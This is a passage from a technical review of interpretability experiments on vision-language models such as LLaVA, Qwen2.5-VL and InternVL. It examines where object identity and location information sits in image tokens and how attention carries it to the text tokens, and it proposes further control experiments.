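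Removing the object tokens reduced the models' ability to draw a box around the object more than their ability to name it. LLaVA-7B's localization score fell from 35.3% to 5.9%, and the other two models also kept only about 16% of theirs. All three kept 33 to 48% of their naming accuracy. Guessing from context would produce this pattern, because a leash and a lawn suggest a dog but not exactly where it stands. The result also counts against the possibility that the models named objects from the outline of the replaced region. If they had recognized a dog-shaped patch of identical vectors, they should have been able to draw a box around it more often.

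In the video models, part of the loss probably came from variation between runs or from the scoring, rather than from the tokens removed. LLaVA-OneVision's image-trained version lost 15.3% of its open answers when Zhang and colleagues replaced 13 high-norm tokens, 14.8% with 100 random tokens and 14.7% with 900, so the loss didn't grow even with 69 times as many tokens replaced. The model lost 59.5% without the object's tokens, and subtracting the roughly 15% baseline leaves an effect of about 45 points.

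### Locations and relations in Qwen2.5-VL

In an August 2026 experiment, Liu and colleagues used photographs of two objects and asked where each one was and how they were related, for instance whether a mug was to the left of a plate. The questions always named both objects, so the experiment didn't test identification. Location accuracy is the success rate averaged over three levels of overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

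| Tokens replaced in Qwen2.5-VL | Locating the first object | Naming the relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| First object's interior | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| First object | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| First object and one ring | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| Random, as many as the row above | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| Second object | 84.3% | 95.8% |

The model's ability to locate an object depended almost entirely on that object's tokens. Replacing the second object's tokens lowered the model's accuracy at locating it from 86.6% to 25.6% and left the first object's score almost unchanged. The model could still name the relation between the two objects when it could no longer locate one of them.

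Liu and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning requires a coarse layout but not precise locations. Their result for this model supports the claim that precise locations aren't required. The two LLaVA models add little evidence because their accuracy on relations was low even before any replacement. LLaVA-7B scored 24.8%, about what guessing among four answers would give, and LLaVA-13B scored 40.2%.

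The surviving relations could come from the position of the other object. In a photograph of just a mug and a plate, a plate on the right suggests that the mug is on the left. Replacing both objects' tokens together would remove this clue, but the experiment never did this.

Another possible source is information about object order in the background tokens, which Cui and colleagues found in the related model Qwen2-VL. They trained probes to read an object's place in a row from its own tokens, and the probes also worked on background tokens in strips aligned with the objects. Strengthening these order signals in every image token of the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B corrected 54.5% of its spatial errors on COCO photographs, compared with 13.1% for random directions, with the strength chosen separately for each item. A language model can therefore use a spatial signal that is spread across the image.

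Background tokens could carry such a signal without copying anything from the object's tokens, because each has its own position, and in images with three evenly spaced objects, a token's position largely determines which object it is near. Order and location are also easier to spread across tokens than identity. The accuracy that remained in Qwen2.5-VL is therefore weak evidence that an encoder copies the identity of a mug or a dog into the background tokens.

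### Why the removals leave the origin open

Removing tokens in LLaVA, LLaVA-Phi and InternVL-3.5 shows that most of the information the language model uses to name an object is in the object's own tokens, and some is in the tokens next to them. General damage from the replacement can't explain this, because replacing the same number of random tokens had so little effect.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second check for general damage to the model. In the video-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT, they replaced an object's tokens with the embedding of its name, such as "towel". Accuracy on open questions rose from 17.3% with the average vector to 82.9%, and inserting the wrong name lowered accuracy. The model could still answer when given the object's identity, so replacing the tokens had not disabled it. They don't report putting the name in background positions, where it might have worked equally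 well.

These results don't show how the object's identity got into its tokens, and the context filter doesn't rule out that the surroundings contributed. If the encoder recognizes a blurred brown patch as a dog only because of the leash beside it, the photograph still passes the filter, because the model fails when the dog is painted out. The model also fails when the dog's tokens are replaced, so it is correct to conclude that those tokens contain the identity, even though part of the evidence for it came from the leash.

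In the ViT-B/32 classifier that Vilas and colleagues studied, the share of object tokens that identified the class fell from 72% to 45% when the surroundings were missing from the input. If LLaVA's encoder behaves similarly, removing the object's tokens also removes some information about its identity that came from outside the object.

The removals also can't show how much object information the encoder sent to the background. Replacing the object's tokens could cause large losses even if the encoder copied much of this information there, because the language model may hardly use the copies while the object's own tokens are present and may be unable to use them well once those tokens are gone.

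To test where the object information comes from, an experimenter could run the encoder with the dog's tokens attending only to one another, then give the language model these tokens with a neutral background. If the model named the dog about as often as it did with the original tokens on the same background, the dog's own region would be enough for the model to name it. If it named the dog much less often, either the original tokens had gained information from their surroundings or the restriction had damaged the new ones. The random control described earlier for blocked attention would help distinguish these explanations.

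## Results of blocking attention to object tokens in the language model

Replacing an object's tokens at the language model's input removes their content for every later token in every layer. Blocking attention is more selective and can show which tokens use information from the object's tokens, and in which layers. Neo and colleagues blocked attention in LLaVA-1.5 on 100 open questions and checked whether the model's first word after "It is a" was still correct.

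### Blocking the last prompt token

The model predicts its next word from the last token of the prompt. Neo and colleagues therefore stopped this token from attending to chosen image tokens, first in windows of about ten layers and then in all layers at once. The table shows the share of the original performance that remained.

| What the last token could not read | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
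|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one ring of neighbors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All image tokens except the object and one ring | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking attention to the object's tokens and one ring of tokens around them reduced performance most in layers 15 to 24, and hardly at all before layer 11. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts object information directly from the object's tokens in its middle to late layers. Blocking attention in all layers caused a drop of 33 points, compared with 18 for the worst single window, so when only one window is blocked, the last token can partly compensate by attending to the object in other layers.

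The table's values are not precise to two decimals. If the model originally answered 90 questions correctly, as the removal results imply, 0.67 is 60 answers and 0.82 is 74. The 95% intervals are then about 56 to 76% and 73 to 89%, which overlap slightly. The results for one ring and two rings differ by a single question.

Blocking attention to the rest of the image lowered the score by 12 points in layers 1 to 10 but had no effect in layers 5 to 14, so the loss depends on the first four layers. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model takes in the wider context in those layers, but general disruption could also explain the loss. Kim and colleagues found that early heads in LLaVA models give image tokens a lot of attention but contribute little to the answer. Blocking hundreds of image tokens in early layers therefore shifts a large share of attention onto the few tokens left unblocked.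 A comparison block that removes an equal share of attention would help separate the two explanations.

Neo and colleagues also tested an earlier proposal that LLaVA gathers a summary of the image in its last few image tokens. They blocked the bottom row of image tokens from attending to the object and its ring, and in a separate run, to all the rows above. Performance stayed at 1.00 for every window of layers and for all layers at once. The model evidently doesn't need the bottom row to collect information for these questions. This doesn't rule out that the row normally receives object information, because the last prompt token could still read the object directly. Rows between the object and the bottom could also relay information. Experiments on LLaVA-Phi-3 gave the same overall pattern.

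### Object information that passes through the prompt

The question tokens and the role tokens, which mark where the model's reply begins, could still attend to the object tokens and pass the object's identity to the last token. The 0.67 therefore does not mean that the model can find two thirds of its answers outside the object's region.

Kim and colleagues identified the role tokens as an important relay. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph, and cut off one text token at a time from the image. The answer's score fell most when they cut off the final token, but cutting off the role tokens also lowered it substantially. When only these few tokens could read the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.7% of the score, and the other nine models kept 82 to 99%. In Neo and colleagues' prompts, the role tokens come before "It is a", so they could still read the object despite the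 block. Kim and colleagues say this is why blocking the last token alone doesn't fully stop the flow of information.

The 97.7% comes from a reduced version of the model, in which only the most important attention heads could attend to the image. The words of the question received almost no image information there, although other studies found that they receive a great deal.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 5,500 questions of six types, blocking attention in nine neighboring layers at a time. For most types, blocking attention from the last token to the image hardly changed the probability of the right answer. Blocking its attention to the question lowered that probability by up to about 30%. Blocking attention from the question to the image lowered it by about 60% on average in the first few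 layers, with a second drop of about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six types. Image patches inside the boxes around the relevant objects accounted for most of the drop around layer 10, and the other patches for most of the drop in the first few layers.

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. They stopped the words of the description from attending to the image in any layer, so that all visual information had to come through the prompt. They compared the new descriptions with the originals using F1, which combines the share of the original objects that the new description kept with the share of its objects that were in the original. The score was 0.4, compared with about 0.8 for a nearly intact model. The prompt tokens had evidently picked up the main objects, but often not the small ones, such as a tube of toothpaste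 beside a sink.

When Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked the prompt tokens from attending to the image but let the description tokens attend to it, the score fell to zero. They take this as evidence that the prompt tokens hold an essential summary of the image. But in their examples, the model's output was that it could not describe images. The model may have failed to detect that its input included an image, in which case the zero score does not show how much object information normally passes through the prompt.

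Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. A knockout tests whether a model can answer without a route, which may not show whether it normally uses that route. They therefore copied internal vectors between two runs with the same question but different photographs. If the text tokens normally deliver the object's identity, copying their vectors from the second run into the first should change the first run's answer to the object in the second photograph.

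With Neo and colleagues' questions and the model Qwen3-VL-4B, the answer followed the image tokens in 96.7% of 61 pairs, even with the text vectors replaced in every layer. For questions about spatial relations, it followed the text vectors in 91.4% of cases. But when Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route for object recognition, the model switched to the text route and maintained its performance. They report the same main findings for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-4B. Much of the 0.67 may therefore come from a fallback that the model rarely uses when nothing is blocked.

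Object recognition also shifted toward the text route when the prompt listed the possible answers. Three of the six question types in Zhang, Yadav and colleagues' study offer a choice, such as "bed or door", and others ask about relations or comparisons. This could explain why the question words mattered so much in that study. The importance of the role tokens is harder to reconcile with the copying result. Salazar and colleagues left special tokens out of the text group, so if the role tokens counted as special, their experiment did not test them.

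For some tasks, blocking attention from the last token to the image misses almost all of the flow of visual information. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) studied how models judge whether a request is safe. Blocking attention from the last token to every image token, in all layers, preserved at least 92% of the difference in verdict between paired images. Blocking attention to the image from the text that follows it preserved only 24 to 56%.

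### Blocking every token after the image

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* stopped all tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens, so that prompt tokens could not relay object information. In the two LLaVA models, blocking this attention in groups of four layers reduced performance most in the early to middle layers and little in the later ones. In InternVL-3.5, it reduced performance most in the middle to late layers.

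According to the paper's method section, the tokens after the image lost access to the object tokens, but according to a figure caption, the image tokens did. The supplement confirms the method section's version. Its caption for the same experiment with six-layer and single-layer blocks describes blocking attention from "post-image tokens to object tokens". The method section also contrasts the design with Neo and colleagues' block on a single text token, which would make little sense if the image tokens were the ones that lost access.

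The supplement also qualifies the result for object identity. The main text reports that blocking groups of layers hurts classification more than blocking single layers does, but the supplement's caption describes classification as largely stable under both six-layer and single-layer blocks, while localization falls sharply. The layer pattern is therefore better established for finding an object than for naming it. The text tokens may still get the name from the object's tokens in the unblocked layers, so stable classification does not show that the name comes from elsewhere.

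The early to middle layers found here seem to conflict with Neo and colleagues' layers 15 to 24, since both studies used LLaVA-1.5. The studies blocked different tokens, which could explain the difference. If object information reaches the prompt tokens around layer 10 and passes from them to the last token later, blocking the whole prompt in early layers would do damage that blocking only the last token there would not. The prompt also listed all of COCO's categories, which may have encouraged the text route, as answer choices did in Salazar and colleagues' experiments. Neither explanation accounts for the later layers in InternVL-3.5, which received the same prompt.

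Even this wider block lets object information reach the text through later image tokens. Using the same photographs, the paper blocked attention in all layers at once and, in a separate experiment, replaced the object's tokens. Replacement also stops later image tokens from getting information from the object. If the model names more objects under the attention block than after replacement, the extra answers may come from information passed through those later tokens, although the two methods also disturb the model differently.

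### Why single attention heads seem unimportant

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Kim and colleagues disabled them one at a time and found that in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score. This result doesn't rule out heads that matter much more than others. An equal share would be about 0.1%, so a head just below the 5% limit would still matter about fifty times as much as an average one.

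Testing heads one at a time also understates their importance when several provide the same information. In an invented example, suppose ten heads each provide one unit of evidence for "dog", and the answer's score reaches its maximum at four units. Disabling any one head leaves nine units, so the score does not change and every head appears useless. Disabling seven leaves three units and lowers the score to 75% of its maximum, and disabling all ten removes the answer.

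To avoid this problem, Kim and colleagues fitted the linear model mentioned earlier to runs with many heads disabled:

$$\hat\pi(x) = x^\top \theta + b$$

The vector $x$ has a 1 for each intact head and a 0 for each disabled one, $\theta$ contains the estimated contributions, and $b$ is a constant. The measured score $\pi(x)$ is scaled to be 0 when every head is disabled and 1 when every head is intact. They did this for 200 photographs, each with one main object that the vision-language model named correctly. The ten vision-language models came from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families and had 1 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the linear model explained 77 to 92% of the variation in the score, depending on the vision-language model.

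Kim and colleagues also used the estimates to measure redundancy. They counted how many top-ranked heads were enough to restore 80% of the score, and how many they had to disable to push it below 20%. The second number was much larger, and the gap grew with model size. Similarly, in the invented example, four heads are enough for the full score, but pushing it below 20% requires disabling all ten.

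The backup heads described earlier can also compensate for a disabled head, so a head may normally contribute a lot even if blocking it has no effect. An experimenter can check for compensation by comparing the outputs of heads in later layers with and without the block. Those heads are compensating if their outputs change in a way that favors the right answer. If their outputs stay the same and the model still answers correctly, the information was already redundant.

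*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* seems to contradict this, because it describes the pathways as selective, with little redundancy. In its activation-patching test, described earlier, only a few heads restored much of the right answer, most of them in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL-3.5. For LLaVA, these layers overlap Neo and colleagues' middle and middle-to-late windows, so the two papers' layer ranges differ less than their labels.

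Kim and colleagues' two counts show that a small number of heads can be enough to restore an answer even if many others could also deliver it, so the patching test doesn't establish low redundancy. The paper later disabled the highest-ranked heads, but it measured the effect on localization, not on naming. The patching test also used yes-or-no questions that named the object, so the heads it found may help confirm a suggested object more than they help name one.

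### Image information in background tokens

To find which image tokens contribute to the answer, Kim and colleagues also disabled a new random 75% of the image tokens 10,000 times per photograph and fitted the same kind of linear model. They limited this analysis to LLaVA models, whose encoder preserves the spatial layout. In their example photographs, most of the important tokens lay on the main object, but only a sparse subset of the object's tokens contributed, along with a few background tokens.

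Kim and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores global information in these background tokens, or that the language model uses them to hold information. Context may also explain their role, since a token that shows only water can raise the score for "boat". The design may also exaggerate the background's role, because a token that adds nothing in the intact photograph can become useful when three quarters of the image tokens are missing. The fitting method penalizes large coefficients, which can push small contributions to zero, so more of the object's tokens may contribute than the maps show.

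The paper does not report what share of the total contribution comes from outside the object. It reports a correlation of 0.70 between a token's contribution and the attention it receives in LLaVA-1.5-7B. But many tokens with high attention contributed little, so an attention map does not reliably show where the model gets an object's identity.

Neo and colleagues emphasize the object's own tokens, while Kim and colleagues emphasize the background. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this.

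| | Neo and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Usually small, such as a cup or a book | The main object in the photograph |
| Control for context | Noise filter for the main dataset | Correct answers only |
| Question | What is on or below something else | What the main object is |
| Intervention | Last prompt token cannot read chosen groups of image tokens | Important text tokens cannot read a random 75% of image tokens |
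| Measure | Whether the answer stays correct | Change in the answer's score |

The results are compatible because a background token can raise the score for "dog" without changing which word the model chooses, so a measure based on correct answers will miss small contributions that a score detects. Neo and colleagues also found that performance fell by 18% when the last token could not read anything outside the object and its ring. Object size could explain the sparse subset, since a large object covers many tokens that may repeat the same identity. Such repetition would also fit the finding that models can usually name an object after its interior tokens are replaced.

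Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. One test would be to apply Kim and colleagues' method to Neo and colleagues' questions and add up the contributions inside and outside each object's mask, for both small and large objects. Repeating this on photographs with the object painted out would show whether the background tokens still contribute as much. If they do, their contribution comes from context. Disabling 10% of the image tokens instead of 75% would show whether the background still matters when most of the image is available.

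### Blocking attention between image tokens

The experiments so far all block text tokens. No published study appears to have blocked only the attention between object and non-object image tokens inside a trained language model and then measured object identity. The experiment in *From Drop-off to Recovery* described earlier comes closest, but it also blocked attention among the object's own tokens.

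*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* removed all attention among image tokens in the language model but let text tokens attend to them. A LLaVA-type model trained this way did clearly worse in every category of test, with both a 3-billion and a 7-billion-parameter language model. *SAISA* (2025) proposes the same restriction to make such models more efficient to train and run. Neither experiment separates object tokens from background tokens. Because the first paper trained its model under the restriction, its result also doesn't show what information passes between image tokens in an ordinary LLaVA.

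The missing test would keep the wider block, which stops all text tokens from attending to the object's tokens, and also stop all other image tokens from attending to them. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the object's tokens include all boundary tokens, and both blocks apply at every layer.

| Condition | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| Intact | 90% |
| Text cannot read the object's tokens | 48% |
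| Neither text nor other image tokens can read them | 36% |
| Object painted out | 12% |

The drop from 48% to 36% means that 12 points depended on other image tokens attending to the object's tokens inside the language model. The remaining 36% can't have come from the object's tokens at this stage, so it must come from what other tokens contained when they left the encoder. Of this, 12 points match the rate of guessing from context. The other 24 would be evidence that the encoder had copied the object's identity into those tokens, although some could also be guesses from context, if the painted-in background made such guesses less likely when that rate was measured.

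The same comparison would show how much later image tokens contributed to the result in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. In that paper, a model usually still named a shape's letter when the text tokens could not attend to the area around the shape.

Blocking attention in the opposite direction would test whether the object's tokens gain information from their surroundings inside the language model. Neo and colleagues found that these tokens increasingly decode to the object's name in later layers. This could be because the language model reworks what each token already contains, or because attention adds information from the background tokens before them. If the name still appears when the object's tokens can attend only to one another, it doesn't depend on background information added in the language model, although the encoder may already have added some.
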